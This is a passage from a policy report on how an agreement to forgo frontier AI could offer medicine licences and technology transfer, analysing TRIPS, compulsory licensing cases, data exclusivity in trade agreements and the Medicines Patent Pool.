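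Limited capacity also makes it hard for least-developed countries to check whether the promise is kept. Their small delegations in Geneva have to cover the whole WTO and several UN agencies, and they struggle to read hundreds of pages of reports. By 2018 no least-developed country had given the Council an assessment of whether the reported programmes worked. Watal and Caminero urge these countries to make such assessments, with outside help. That would produce better evidence, but it would leave the poorest governments responsible for investigating whether rich countries had done what they promised.

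### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In its 2018 proposal, the LDC Group asked the Council to agree on what "incentives" means and to have developed countries report only incentives meant for least-developed countries. Its two examples were giving companies that transfer technology an advantage in bidding for government contracts and paying them royalties.

The current proposal, from the G-90 coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least-developed countries, is milder. It offers an illustrative list of incentives that governments could consult when designing or reporting programmes. South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) describes the list, which includes grants, tax exemptions, risk insurance and licences to government-owned technology. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, welcomes the proposal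 as a way out of the deadlock, but governments would not have to adopt any of the incentives.

Even this has not passed. The WTO's General Council took no decision on it in December 2025, and the TRIPS Council was still discussing it in April 2026, after that year's ministerial conference in Cameroon. TRIPS requires a review of the whole agreement, but none has ever taken place, according to *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026).

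From 1995 until the Cameroon conference, WTO members agreed not to bring "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS, in which a country argues that it lost an expected benefit although nobody broke a rule. SUFE's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026), which reproduces the WTO's summary, reports that this moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026. A least-developed country might now argue that it never received the technology it was led to expect. It would still have to show what it could reasonably have expected from such a vague article, and even if it won, the losing government would not have to withdraw the measure at issue. Most developing countries wanted to keep the moratorium because richer countries could use the same kind of complaint against their health policies.

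An ordinary complaint looks no more promising. Moon noted in 2008 that no least-developed country had brought one over Article 66.2, and thought it unclear how a panel would decide. So far these countries have responded most effectively by delaying their own obligations under TRIPS. Zambia argued in 2001 that least-developed countries might be unable to apply TRIPS on time without a viable technological base, and the WTO has since extended their exemption three times.

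### A clause that a government could be caught breaking

An AI agreement could avoid these problems by naming the product, the recipient, the date and the remedy. Nobody can list the medicines of the 2030s in advance, but the agreement can let the forgoing state choose them as they appear. The sums and periods below are only illustrative:

> Each January, the forgoing state may choose one medicine that the frontier state's drug regulator first approved within the past five years, and shall name the factory, at home or abroad, that will make it. By 1 July of that year, the frontier state shall deliver to the factory a licence under every patent that would prevent it from making the medicine and supplying the forgoing state, at a royalty of no more than 5 per cent of sales. By the same date, it shall deliver the full manufacturing instructions and permission for the forgoing state's regulator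 to rely on the trial data. For the next twelve months it shall provide, at its own expense, engineers who have made the medicine. The transfer is complete when the factory has made three consecutive batches that pass the original manufacturer's quality tests. The deadline for completion is two years after that 1 July. An inspector whom both states appointed at signing shall decide whether each deadline has been met. For each month of delay, the forgoing state shall receive $2 million from a deposit that the frontier state made at signing and must keep at $48 million. Payments stop for any period of delay that the inspector finds was caused by the forgoing state or the factory. A patent owner's refusal to cooperate does not excuse the frontier state.

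Suppose the forgoing state chooses the kidney tablet in January 2032. If the factory has the patent licence by 1 July but no manufacturing instructions, the frontier state is in breach, and the forgoing state starts receiving money without having to win a lawsuit. Under Article 66.2, the frontier state could have reported a training course for patent officials and challenged the forgoing state to explain why that was not enough.

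Paragraph 4 makes the frontier state responsible for resolving private ownership. That government can pay the company, change its law or lose its deposit. The clause also separates the two sides' responsibilities, so a frontier state cannot blame the factory for failing to use instructions it never received. Two years is reasonable for a tablet, but a vaccine would need longer.

A frontier state would probably accept such a duty for far fewer products than it would cover with a vague promise. It would also worry that a rich forgoing state would pick the best-selling drug every year, so it might insist on a cap on the drug's sales or a higher royalty for rich countries.

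The agreement could also let a state suspend its promise to forgo frontier AI if the transfers failed, much as the least-developed countries postponed their TRIPS obligations. This would be a serious threat from a country able to build frontier AI, but carrying it out would create the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. A least-developed country could not make that threat, so it would depend on the deposit.

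## HIV medicines, the Doha Declaration and compulsory licences

A forgoing state that never received the technology it was promised could still use compulsory licensing, which TRIPS allows every WTO member. Governments and drug companies fought over this power during the HIV epidemic, and the resulting rules largely determine how much a frontier state's offer would add to what a forgoing state could already do.

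### The price of HIV treatment

Combination therapy reached rich countries in 1996 and cut their death rate from HIV/AIDS by 84 per cent within four years. Weber and Mills (2010), in *A one-time-only combination*, put the therapy's price at $10,000 to $15,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350 a year. India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves, so several firms could copy the drugs and compete on price. By 2008 generics, mostly from India, made up 95 per cent by volume of donor-funded HIV medicines (‘t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018, *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities*).

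Many governments were unsure whether they could legally buy these copies. South Africa passed a law in 1997 that would let it import patented medicines from countries where they cost less. The national drug manufacturers' association and about forty companies sued in 1998, arguing that the law violated TRIPS and the South African constitution. The case drew protests around the world, and the companies dropped it in April 2001. That autumn, after the anthrax attacks in the United States, American officials threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. This made it hard for them to object when poorer countries proposed to do the same for HIV drugs.

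WTO ministers adopted the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* in Doha on 14 November 2001. They agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent Members" from protecting public health, and that each country may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency. Correa and Ido (2021) regard this confirmation of existing rights as the declaration's main contribution.

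The declaration also exempted least-developed countries from having to protect medicine patents, originally until 2016. The exemption covers the protection of trial data as well. A country that uses it owes the patent owner nothing, but loses the exemption when it leaves the United Nations list of least-developed countries.

### The conditions in Article 31

Article 31 of the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), the amended text of TRIPS, sets conditions for compulsory licences but does not restrict the grounds for issuing them. A government can issue one because a drug costs too much, because supplies are short, or because the patent owner refuses to license it. The government does not have to declare an emergency first; an emergency only removes the duty to negotiate with the patent owner beforehand.

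Normally, a firm that wants a compulsory licence must first ask the patent owner for a voluntary one on reasonable commercial terms and wait a reasonable time. The government can skip this step in an emergency. It can also skip it for "public non-commercial use", such as buying drugs for public hospitals, but must then inform the owner promptly.

The government must consider each case on its merits and limit the licence to a stated purpose. The owner may keep selling the product and can ask the government to end the licence once the circumstances that led to it have ended. For semiconductor technology, a government may issue a licence only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct, so a forgoing state has less power over patents on AI chips than over patents on medicines.

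The patent owner must receive "adequate remuneration", which takes into account the economic value of the licence. TRIPS does not set a rate. Thailand chose 0.5 per cent of sales for its HIV licences, Brazil chose 1.5 per cent, and India set 6 per cent for a cancer drug in 2012. The owner can ask a court or other independent authority to review the payment and the licence.

Finally, the licence must be "predominantly for the supply of the domestic market". Neither this condition nor the duty to negotiate applies if the licence corrects anti-competitive conduct. South Africa nearly used that exception in 2003. Its Competition Commission found that GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim had abused their dominance in HIV medicines, partly by charging excessive prices, as *Patent challenges in the procurement and supply of generic new essential medicines* describes. The companies settled by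 licensing generic firms.

### Countries without factories

The domestic-market rule makes it hard for a country that cannot make a drug itself to import a copy. If the country has to buy from a factory in Canada, and the patent owner also holds a Canadian patent, the factory needs a Canadian compulsory licence, which Article 31 allows only if most of the output stays in Canada. Countries could avoid this problem by buying from India while it had no patents on medicines, but India had to introduce them in 2005, so patent owners can now block Indian copies of many newer drugs.

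WTO members agreed on a waiver on 30 August 2003, and a 2017 amendment made it permanent as Article 31bis. It works as follows:

1. The importing country notifies the WTO of the drug it needs and the expected quantity. Unless it is a least-developed country, it must also show that it cannot make enough itself.
2. If the drug is patented there, the importing country issues its own compulsory licence. A least-developed country can rely on its exemption instead.
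3. The exporting country licenses a manufacturer to make only the quantity needed and to send all of it to the importing country.
4. The manufacturer marks the product so that customs officers can recognize it, and publishes the quantities online before shipping.
5. The owner receives one payment, in the exporting country, based on the drug's value to the importing country.

Article 31bis covers only pharmaceutical products, including their active ingredients and the diagnostic kits needed to use them, so it would not help a state that gave up frontier AI and wanted a foreign factory to make a patented battery. Several rich members, including the European Union, Japan, Canada and the United States, declared that they would not use the system as importers. If Japan gave up frontier AI, it could license a Japanese factory to make a new drug but could not import the drug under Article 31bis,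 even in an emergency.

### The shipment from Canada to Rwanda

Only one country has received medicine under these rules. In 2004 Canada passed a law allowing exports under the waiver, and Apotex, a Canadian generic company, agreed to develop a tablet combining three HIV drugs. Weber and Mills describe the early steps. Most of the later dates and quantities come from a statement that Canada made to the TRIPS Council in 2010 and that KEI, an American advocacy group, published.

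| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | Apotex agrees to make the tablet |
| September 2005 | Canada's cabinet adds it to the list of drugs eligible for export |
| December 2005 | Apotex applies to Health Canada, the drug regulator |
| June 2006 | Health Canada completes its review, but no country has asked for the drug |
| 13 July 2007 | Apotex asks three companies for voluntary licences |
| 17 July 2007 | Rwanda notifies the WTO that it expects to import 260,000 packs (15.6 million tablets) over two years |
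| 4 September 2007 | Apotex applies for a compulsory licence |
| 19 September 2007 | Canada's Commissioner of Patents grants it |
| October 2007 | Canada notifies the WTO, and Rwanda invites bids to supply the drug |
| May 2008 | Apotex announces that it has won the contract |
| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships another 7,628,000 |

The two shipments came to 14.4 million tablets, enough to treat about 20,000 people for a year at the usual two a day.

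The licensing procedure took just over two months, which Canada cited as evidence that its system had worked well. That figure excludes the year in which Apotex had an approved drug but no buyer. Several countries told Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, that they did not want to identify themselves because they feared pressure from drug companies and the World Bank. Rwanda came forward after the Clinton Foundation put it in touch with Apotex.

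Apotex also had little reason to use the system again. It sold the tablets for the cost of their ingredients and could have lost Rwanda's tender even after getting the licence. Canadian law limited the licence to two years and did not allow Apotex to renew it to supply more tablets. When Apotex later asked the patent owners for voluntary licences to supply other countries, they refused to discuss the request.

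Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues found four other attempts to use the export system, none of which led to a shipment (*TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, 2026). Two were the Canadian and Bolivian sides of a proposed sale of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, which stalled because the vaccine was not on Canada's list. They attribute the lack of use partly to the system's complexity and partly to easier options, such as buying from a country where the drug is not patented. These easier options will matter less for new medicines, which companies can now patent in India.

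### How often governments use compulsory licences

Ordinary compulsory licences are much more common. ‘t Hoen and colleagues found 176 instances between 2001 and 2016 in which 89 countries used, or considered using, TRIPS flexibilities and related measures to obtain medicines. The figure needs some care, because it includes requests and announcements as well as licences:

- 100 instances involved compulsory licences, including those for government use. Governments carried out 81 of them.
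- 40 involved the exemption for least-developed countries.
- 32 did not rely on a TRIPS flexibility. In 26 of these, a government told its supplier that no relevant patent existed, although in 22 cases one did.
- The remaining four involved research exceptions or imports of the owner's own product from a cheaper market.

HIV and related diseases accounted for 137 of the 176. Most of these purchases were made quietly as part of routine procurement. Suppliers wanted written assurance that nobody would sue them, and a short government letter could provide it.

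Dunn and colleagues extended the count to 2024 and found 149 instances of compulsory licensing, of which governments carried out 91. The success rate fell from 70 per cent for instances up to 2016 to a third for those since, though a quarter of the recent cases were still pending. High-income countries accounted for 54 per cent of instances between 2015 and 2024, up from 15 per cent in the decade before, as patients demanded expensive drugs for cancer and rare diseases.

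A government can also benefit from threatening a compulsory licence without issuing one. In 23 of the 49 instances where governments did not go through with a licence, the patent owner had offered a discount, a donation or a voluntary licence. The timing suggests that the threat often helped to bring about these offers, though it does not prove it.

### Retaliation against Thailand, Colombia and others

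Thailand issued a compulsory licence for the HIV drug efavirenz in November 2006, and in January 2007 it did the same for Abbott's HIV drug Kaletra and a heart medicine. Abbott responded in March by withdrawing its applications to register seven new medicines in Thailand. One was a version of Kaletra that did not need refrigeration, which matters in a hot country. In April, Abbott cut Kaletra's price for Thailand and more than forty other countries.

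The US government put Thailand on its Priority Watch List, an annual list of countries whose protection of intellectual property it considers seriously inadequate. A listing carries no automatic penalty, but Weber and Mills argue that it stalls trade talks and serves as a warning to other countries. In 2009, the United States welcomed the new Thai government's stated intention to reduce uncertainty about its compulsory licensing policy.

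Brazil issued a compulsory licence for the HIV drug efavirenz in May 2007. Merck, which owned the patent, charged $1.59 a tablet and had offered a 30 per cent discount, while Indian generics cost about $0.45. Brazil first imported the drug from India because its state laboratory, Farmanguinhos, could not produce its own version until early 2009. The licence allowed the laboratory to make the drug but did not provide any help from Merck with the manufacturing process.

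The pressure can extend beyond trade. When Colombia considered a compulsory licence for the cancer drug imatinib in 2016, US officials threatened to withdraw money for its peace process, according to ’t Hoen and colleagues. Colombia cut the drug's price instead of issuing the licence. Such cases are a small share of the total, but they involved middle-income countries with sizeable markets, the kind of countries a frontier state would probably most want in an AI agreement.

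The end of the WTO's moratorium on non-violation complaints in March 2026 has added some legal uncertainty. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that countries still cannot bring such complaints until members agree on rules for them, but warns that the lapse may discourage governments. Article 31bis rules out these complaints against anything done under its export system, but Article 31 has no similar protection for ordinary compulsory licences.

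### Licences in Colombia, Russia and India since 2023

Colombia tried again with dolutegravir, a recommended first-line HIV drug owned by ViiV Healthcare and Shionogi. The government declared access to the drug a matter of public interest in October 2023 and issued a licence for government use in April 2024. The first generic shipment arrived in February 2025, sixteen months after the declaration. Make Medicines Affordable's *Colombia Secures Landmark Ruling on HIV Drug Access* (2026) reports that by August 2025 the government had bought nearly 820,000 bottles at an average of about $5 each. A month's supply of the branded drug had cost about $141.

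The companies argued that the licence was unlawful because it did not set a clear end date. The court of the Andean Community, a regional trade bloc, rejected their claim on 27 April 2026, holding that a government can tie the length of a licence to "objective, verifiable" conditions. Three other challenges are still pending in Colombian courts, but the government has been able to buy generics in the meantime.

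Russia's recent licences have more to do with industrial policy. In November 2026 an appeal court granted the Russian company Promomed a licence for dolutegravir, according to ITPCru's *Russia* (2026). Promomed had proposed a royalty of 1.7 per cent and argued that relying on suppliers from "unfriendly" countries could lead to shortages, but Russia's health ministry said supplies were sufficient. A rival that had not agreed to forgo frontier AI could grant similar licences against a frontier state, which would then have less to offer that rival as a reward.

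In India, the Kerala High Court suggested in September 2026 that the national government could use its patent powers to make breast cancer drugs affordable. Thomas reports in *Government can invoke compulsory licensing under Patents Act* that the court left the decision to the government.

### The effect on research and launches

Drug companies argue that compulsory licences discourage research, because investors will not pay for trials if governments can take away the profit from a successful drug. Companies may also delay launching a drug in a country that is likely to license it. Abbott's retaliation in Thailand shows that this risk is real, but one case is little evidence of how often it happens. A later section covers broader studies of patents and drug launches.

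The evidence on how compulsory licences affect research is more reassuring. In *Cheap Drugs at What Price to Innovation* (2003), the legal scholar Colleen Chien compared companies' patenting and other research activity before and after six compulsory licences on drugs in the 1980s and 1990s. She found no uniform decline. She suggested that a licence does most harm when companies can predict it and it affects an important market. A licence in Rwanda would hardly change the expected return on an HIV drug sold mainly in America and Europe. It could change the return on a malaria drug much more, because nearly all the buyers live in poorer countries.

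Correa (2018) disputes the companies' argument in *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, pointing out that the number of new medicines approved each year fell after TRIPS strengthened patents worldwide. This is weak evidence, because science and regulation also affect approvals, and approvals in the United States have since recovered to around fifty a year.

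An AI agreement could meet both of Chien's conditions. If many rich states joined and a treaty promised cheap licences to all of them, companies could predict the loss and it would affect their main markets. The frontier state might then have to compensate the companies to keep new drugs coming.

### What a promised licence would add

A promised licence is worth only what it adds to this fallback. For the kidney tablet described earlier, that might be fairly little. Suppose a middle-income state has 100,000 patients and would otherwise treat them all with the original drug at $3,000 each a year. A generic at $150 would save it $285 million a year before royalties, or $2.85 billion over ten years. If a compulsory licence took sixteen months to produce its first shipment, as in Colombia, a promised licence that took effect at launch would add about $380 million, or 13 per cent of the ten-year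 saving.

The promise would be worth far more, possibly the full $2.85 billion, if fear of retaliation kept the state from issuing compulsory licences at all. It would also add a great deal for a vaccine or other product that local firms could not copy without the owner's know-how, because Article 31 does not require the owner to share it. Rules on trial data can also block a compulsory licence unless national law makes an exception.

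Compulsory licences can also work poorly where local production is expensive. Beall, Kuhn and Attaran (2015) compared the prices of HIV drugs under 30 compulsory licences with those that international buyers paid. In 19 cases the price under the compulsory licence was higher than the international median. A promised licence would avoid this problem if it let the forgoing state buy from any efficient factory abroad instead of limiting it to domestic manufacture.

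Least-developed countries are already exempt from having to enforce medicine patents at home, so they would gain more from a licence that let a factory in India or the frontier state supply them than from one that covered only domestic production. They would gain most if the licence covered several countries and set no fixed quantity, because the factory could then plan for a larger market than Apotex had in Rwanda.

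A frontier state could offer some of this without any company's cooperation. It controls its own trade lists and aid budgets, so it could promise not to punish a forgoing state for issuing compulsory licences. It could also grant export licences on request to factories in its own territory. These promises would cost it less than buying patent rights, but they would not stop a company from withdrawing its drugs, as Abbott did.

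Retaliation also lets the frontier state make its offer look more generous than it is. The harder it punishes compulsory licensing, the more a promised licence seems to be worth, even though part of that value is only relief from its own threats. A forgoing state should compare the offer with what it could do if nobody threatened it. It should also refuse any clause that requires it to give up compulsory licensing in return, because it would need that fallback if the promised licences never came.

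## Trade agreements and exclusive rights over drug trial data

A compulsory licence overrides a patent, but a regulator must still approve the generic. In many countries, the original company controls the evidence needed for approval. TRIPS contains few rules on this evidence. Most of the stricter rules come from trade agreements with the United States or Europe. Lawyers call these rules TRIPS-plus because they protect intellectual property more strongly than TRIPS requires.

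### What Article 39.3 requires

A regulator can approve a generic based on the original company's trials without showing the generic firm the trial data or even rereading it. Many smaller agencies never had the full results and rely on the drug's approval by an American or European regulator.

Article 39.3 of TRIPS protects trial data that a company must submit to get a medicine or farm chemical approved. According to Dhar's *Article 39.3 of the TRIPS Agreement*, this protection applies only if the product contains a new chemical entity and the data are undisclosed and took considerable effort to produce. Governments must protect such data against "unfair commercial use" and, with some exceptions, against disclosure. Article 39.3 doesn't define unfair commercial use or set a period of protection.

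't Hoen (2025) traces the article's wording to an older treaty rule against dishonest business practices. That rule would cover a firm that stole a rival's trial data and submitted it as its own, but probably not a regulator that approved a copy of a drug because the original worked. A World Health Organization commission took this narrower view, according to a presentation by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Buick (2019) recounts that negotiators considered requiring exclusive rights over trial data and rejected the idea, which also supports the narrower view. The United States disagreed and brought a WTO complaint against Argentina, but the two governments settled in 2002 without resolving what the article means.

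Data exclusivity goes further by barring the regulator, for a fixed period, from relying on the original trials to approve a rival's copy. The United States gives five years for a new small-molecule drug and twelve for a biologic, a medicine made from living cells. The company gets the right automatically on approval, without having to show that the drug is inventive. A rival can't ask a court to invalidate the right as it could a patent.

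### A drug with no local patent

Suppose the maker of the kidney tablet never applied for a patent in a middle-income state that forgoes frontier AI. A local firm can copy the tablet, and the regulator takes a year to review each application to sell a medicine.

| Date | Without data exclusivity | With five years of data exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | The frontier state approves the original | The frontier state approves the original |
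| January 2032 | The forgoing state approves the original, and the local firm applies to sell its copy | The forgoing state approves the original, and the five years begin |
| January 2033 | The copy goes on sale | The regulator still cannot consider a copy |
| January 2037 | Patients have had the copy for four years | Exclusivity ends, and the local firm applies |
| January 2038 | Patients have had the copy for five years | The copy goes on sale |

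With the 100,000 patients and the prices used earlier, the copy would save $285 million a year, so a five-year delay would cost the country about $1.4 billion, even though no patent is involved.

Suppose the company does have a local patent, and the government issues a compulsory licence in January 2033. The local firm may make the tablet but can't sell it until 2038, because the licence doesn't let the regulator rely on the company's trial data any sooner. The firm could run its own trials, but they would be expensive and hard to justify ethically, since some patients would get a placebo even though doctors already knew the drug worked. The European Commission confirmed in a 2006 letter about the flu drug Tamiflu that EU law at the time made no exception to exclusivity for emergencies or compulsory licences.

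The five years of exclusivity run from local approval, so a company that registers its drug late also delays generics. The agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA) also stops generic firms from relying on a foreign approval, and lets countries give the original company up to five years to apply locally. A tablet approved abroad in 2030 might then have no generic until 2040 or later.

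Governments can limit the harm from data exclusivity. Chile, which has a trade agreement with the United States, withdraws exclusivity when it issues a compulsory licence. It also denies exclusivity if a company applies in Chile more than twelve months after the drug's first foreign approval.

### Patent linkage and longer patents

Patent linkage makes a regulator delay or refuse approval of a generic when the original company says a patent covers it. In the United States, a company that sues promptly can usually delay approval for up to 30 months while the case proceeds. Without linkage, the generic could go on sale and the company would have to persuade a judge to stop it. Linkage can therefore keep a generic off the market even when the patent is doubtful. It may also make a compulsory licence useless if the regulator's rules take no account of the licence.

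Patent term extension adds time to the usual twenty years to make up for slow patent offices or long drug reviews. A licence for a fixed number of years could therefore run out before the patent does. The United States also presses other countries to offer extensions. In July 2026 it took trade action against Brazil over practices including slow patent examination with no way to restore the lost time. C4IP, an American coalition that favours strong patents, welcomed the action in its *Comments Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers to U.S. Exports for 2027 Reporting* (2026) and complained that Brazil still has no data protection for medicines.

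### Jordan after its American trade agreement

Jordan introduced data exclusivity when it joined the WTO in 2000 and signed a trade agreement with the United States the same year. Oxfam's *All Costs, No Benefits* (2007) examined 103 medicines that foreign companies had launched since 2001 but not patented in Jordan. At least 79 per cent had no generic competitor, which Oxfam attributed to exclusivity. It estimated that the lack of competition cost Jordan between $6.3 million and $22 million from 2002 to mid-2006. New drugs for diabetes and heart disease cost two to six times as much in Jordan as in Egypt, which did not have the same rules.

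The study shows clearly that many unpatented drugs had no generic, but its explanation is less convincing. Jordan is a small market, and generic firms might have ignored some of these drugs anyway. Egypt keeps medicine prices low by regulation, so exclusivity does not explain all of the price gap. Oxfam also reported that medicine prices in Jordan had risen 20 per cent since 2001, and attributed part of the increase to the new rules. But Jordan's currency is tied to the dollar, and the euro's sharp rise against the dollar in those years made European medicines more expensive.

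In a 2007 reply, Michael Ryan of George Washington University accused Oxfam of misinformation and argued that stronger protection had helped Jordan's drug exporters and brought clinical research to the country. These gains could be real without contradicting Oxfam's finding on generics, because a policy that helps exporters can still harm patients. A later study by Ryan Abbott and Jordanian colleagues (2012) estimated that delayed generics cost private buyers about $18 million in 2004, well above Oxfam's annual range. Jordan's drug regulator has since acknowledged in submissions to a UN panel that exclusivity caused harm, according to the legal scholar Barqawi, whose work is discussed on the blog Barnoldlaw (2019).

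### Guatemala under CAFTA

According to a press release from CPATH, an American research centre, Guatemala reversed its data protection law five times between 1999 and 2005, under pressure from drug companies and American officials on one side and patients' groups on the other. CAFTA then made data protection a treaty obligation.

CPATH's directors, Ellen Shaffer and Joseph Brenner, studied the rules' effects in Guatemala in *A Trade Agreement's Impact on Access to Generic Drugs* (2009). They checked which versions of selected drugs Guatemalans could buy and interviewed health officials and activists. They found that the rules had delayed new generics and removed some already on sale. Generic versions of some drugs would go on sale in the United States before anyone could legally sell them in Guatemala. Avirgan's summary for the Economic Policy Institute notes that the affected drugs included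 treatments for leukaemia and glaucoma.

The price comparisons are weaker evidence. Colorlines' *The War Over Drugs in Central America and Washington* reported that a brand could cost up to 850 per cent more than a local generic. But Shaffer and Brenner compared protected brands with cheaper drugs of the same class, which didn't always contain the same molecule. The widest gap was between a newer long-acting insulin, at about $50, and an older insulin, at about $6. Some patients do better on the newer one, so exclusivity can't account for the whole difference. Shaffer and Brenner also chose which drugs to compare and didn't measure total spending, so their study can't show how much the rules cost Guatemala overall.

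### The companies' case for exclusivity

Companies argue that they need exclusivity to recover the cost of trials, which generic firms don't have to repeat. Patents usually let them do this, but some drugs reach the market with little or no patent life left. Exclusivity gives these drugs a guaranteed period of protected sales. In its *Comments on Unfair and Non-Reciprocal Trade Practices* (2025), PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, argued that companies need protection for both patents and trial data to develop new treatments. Goldman and colleagues (2011) predicted from a simulation that longer exclusivity in the United States would lead to more new drugs.

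That argument is much stronger for America than for Jordan. Even Oxfam's highest estimate, $22 million over four and a half years, covered dozens of medicines and would not pay for one large trial. But if many rich countries withdrew exclusivity together, companies would have good reason to cut research.

Companies also argue that exclusivity brings earlier launches, because they can register a drug without a copy appearing a year later. This is plausible for a country with strong generic firms and few patents, but Oxfam found little sign of earlier launches in Jordan. Exclusivity that starts at local approval gives a company no reason to hurry unless the country also sets a deadline for applying, as Chile does with its twelve-month limit.

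Governments could instead let generic firms use the data in return for paying part of the trial costs, as American law does for pesticides after an initial period of exclusive use. If trials of the kidney tablet cost $300 million and the forgoing state accounts for 2 per cent of world sales, its share would be $6 million, or about eight days of the savings from the generic. Agreeing on what the trials cost would be the hard part, since only the company has the accounts.

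### Trade deals and reforms since 2025

The United States has sometimes softened its demands. In 2007 Democrats in Congress secured looser rules for Peru, Colombia and Panama. Oxfam America welcomed the effort in *Pull Back on Stringent Intellectual Property Rules in Trade Deals Encouraging*. Citeline reported in *Biologic Exclusivity Provision In USMCA Is Boon To Generics Industry* that in 2019 Democrats removed a requirement for ten years of biologic exclusivity from the new North American trade agreement.

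Recent deals go in the other direction. Indonesia's agreement with the United States, signed in February 2026, calls for at least five years of data exclusivity from Indonesian approval. It preserves Indonesia's right to protect public health under the Doha Declaration, which should leave room for generics made under a compulsory licence. The agreement calls only for transparency and fair procedure in compulsory licensing, although *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that it attacks the practice.

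Argentina promised less on exclusivity. The *United States of America–Argentine Republic Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment* (2026) requires only a report on whether a data protection regime would be feasible. But Argentina must repeal the guidelines that help its examiners reject weak drug patents, and it may not make American companies hand over production processes as a condition of doing business. It must also accept FDA approval as sufficient evidence for medicines made in the United States. That provision does not cover licensed copies made in Argentina, though an AI agreement could extend it to them.

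Neither deal had clearly taken effect. Argentina's still needed national approval in March 2026, according to the EU IP Helpdesk's *Argentina-US trade agreement paves way for significant IP reform* (2026), and Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described Indonesia's as "proposed" in October. Indonesia had made its concessions in return for the United States cutting a threatened tariff from 32 to 19 per cent. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs almost immediately afterwards, so Indonesia would be making concessions to avoid a threat that no longer had a legal basis. The Argentine text also leaves the United States free to impose new tariffs. A state that gave up frontier AI in return for a president's promise would run a similar risk, so it should ask for terms that Congress has approved.

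New medicines in the EU currently get eight years of data protection, followed by two years of market protection, when regulators may process an application for a generic but nobody may sell it. Under a reform agreed in December 2025, the standard period of market protection will fall to one year, according to Taylor Wessing's *The 2026 Pharma Package*, but companies will be able to qualify for a longer period. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The EU Pharma Package* expects the changes to take effect in 2028 at the earliest.

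The EU also adopted a regulation in December 2025 that allows a single compulsory licence to cover the whole Union in a declared crisis. The European Commission's 2023 draft of the medicines reform proposed suspending the data and market protection that would otherwise block a firm with a compulsory licence in a public health emergency, which would fix the Tamiflu problem. Neither measure would help with a chronic illness such as kidney disease.

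China's drug regulations of May 2026 also include exclusive rights over trial data, according to China IPR's *Comparing IP Commitments Chart* (2026). Both leading frontier AI states therefore now have such rights in their own law.

### AI-designed drugs with weak patents

Data exclusivity may become the main protection for drugs whose patents fail because no human conceived the molecule. Regulators grant it without asking who invented the drug, so a new molecule that an AI agent designed from a one-line request would qualify as long as a company ran the trials.

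AI also strengthens the companies' argument by making discovery cheaper. Insilico found rentosertib in about a year and a half, but its trials will have taken at least six years by the time Phase III results are released. If trials account for most of the cost, it makes sense to reward the company that pays for them. Frontier states may therefore respond to weak patents by lengthening exclusivity and pressing other countries to do the same.

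In a country with data exclusivity but no valid patent on the drug, permission to use the trial data would be the only legal right worth licensing. For the kidney tablet, it would be worth about $1.4 billion. Brazil has no exclusivity for medicines, so the permission would be worth nothing there. A frontier state could make it valuable by demanding exclusivity in a trade deal, then waive that exclusivity in an AI agreement, leaving Brazil no better off than before.

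### The waiver a licence would need

The simplest waiver is a letter in which the company allows the forgoing state's regulator to rely on its trial data. Exclusivity rules generally permit this, since they bar reliance only without the data owner's consent. The letter should apply to every manufacturer that supplies the country, including foreign ones, and should cover data from later trials of new uses or children's doses. It should also let the regulator rely on foreign approvals, waive any separate market protection, and bind anyone who later buys the rights to the drug.

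A frontier state could also promise not to treat early approval of generics as a breach of its trade agreements. It could do this for every medicine at once, without the companies' cooperation. But the forgoing state's own law also grants exclusivity, and a company could sue in its courts until the legislature changed that law. Least-developed countries also need to check whether they are bound to grant exclusivity. TRIPS exempts them from protecting trial data, but the exemption doesn't release them from promises in other treaties, and Bangladesh and Cambodia have both signed recent deals with the United States.

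Other countries may also have to agree. *UK commits to pharma IP protection in Swiss trade deal* (Barrie, 2026) reports that Britain and Switzerland agreed in July 2026 not to shorten their existing exclusivity periods. If Britain gave up frontier AI and the United States agreed to early generics in return, Britain couldn't shorten exclusivity in its law without breaking its promise to Switzerland. To allow the generics, it would need Swiss agreement or a letter of consent from each company.

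## The Medicines Patent Pool and the lenacapavir licence

Companies already give this kind of consent when they license generic firms to supply poorer countries. A good voluntary licence combines permission to use the patents with know-how and a waiver of data exclusivity, so it is the closest existing model for what a frontier state would promise. But the companies choose which countries to include and usually leave out those where they expect to make money.

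### How the Pool works

The Medicines Patent Pool is a non-profit in Geneva that obtains licences from drug companies and passes them on to generic manufacturers. Unitaid, an international agency that funds new health products, established it in 2010, according to the Pool's *Licensing for Public Health*.

The Pool first decides which drugs to pursue, and publishes a list of priorities. The Medicines Patent Pool (2024) lists criteria that include how many people have the disease, how good the alternatives are, where the drug is patented and how long the patents have left. The Pool also considers whether the drug is simple to make and whether generic firms could earn anything from it. The kidney tablet would do well on most of these criteria if it had a patent in India with fifteen years to run. The Pool's director, Charles Gore, explained in Devex's *COVID-19 puts a spotlight on the Medicines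 Patent Pool* that negotiations with the patent holder can take two years. If the tablet's patent had only three years left, it would hardly be worth the effort.

Once the Pool has a licence, it invites manufacturers to apply and grants sublicences to several of them, so that they compete on price. According to Morin (2020), in *Public health licensing*, the Pool's staff then hold quarterly reviews with the manufacturers, monitor their sales reports and track their applications to regulators. They also help with the supply of active ingredients and, where the licence provides for it, the transfer of know-how.

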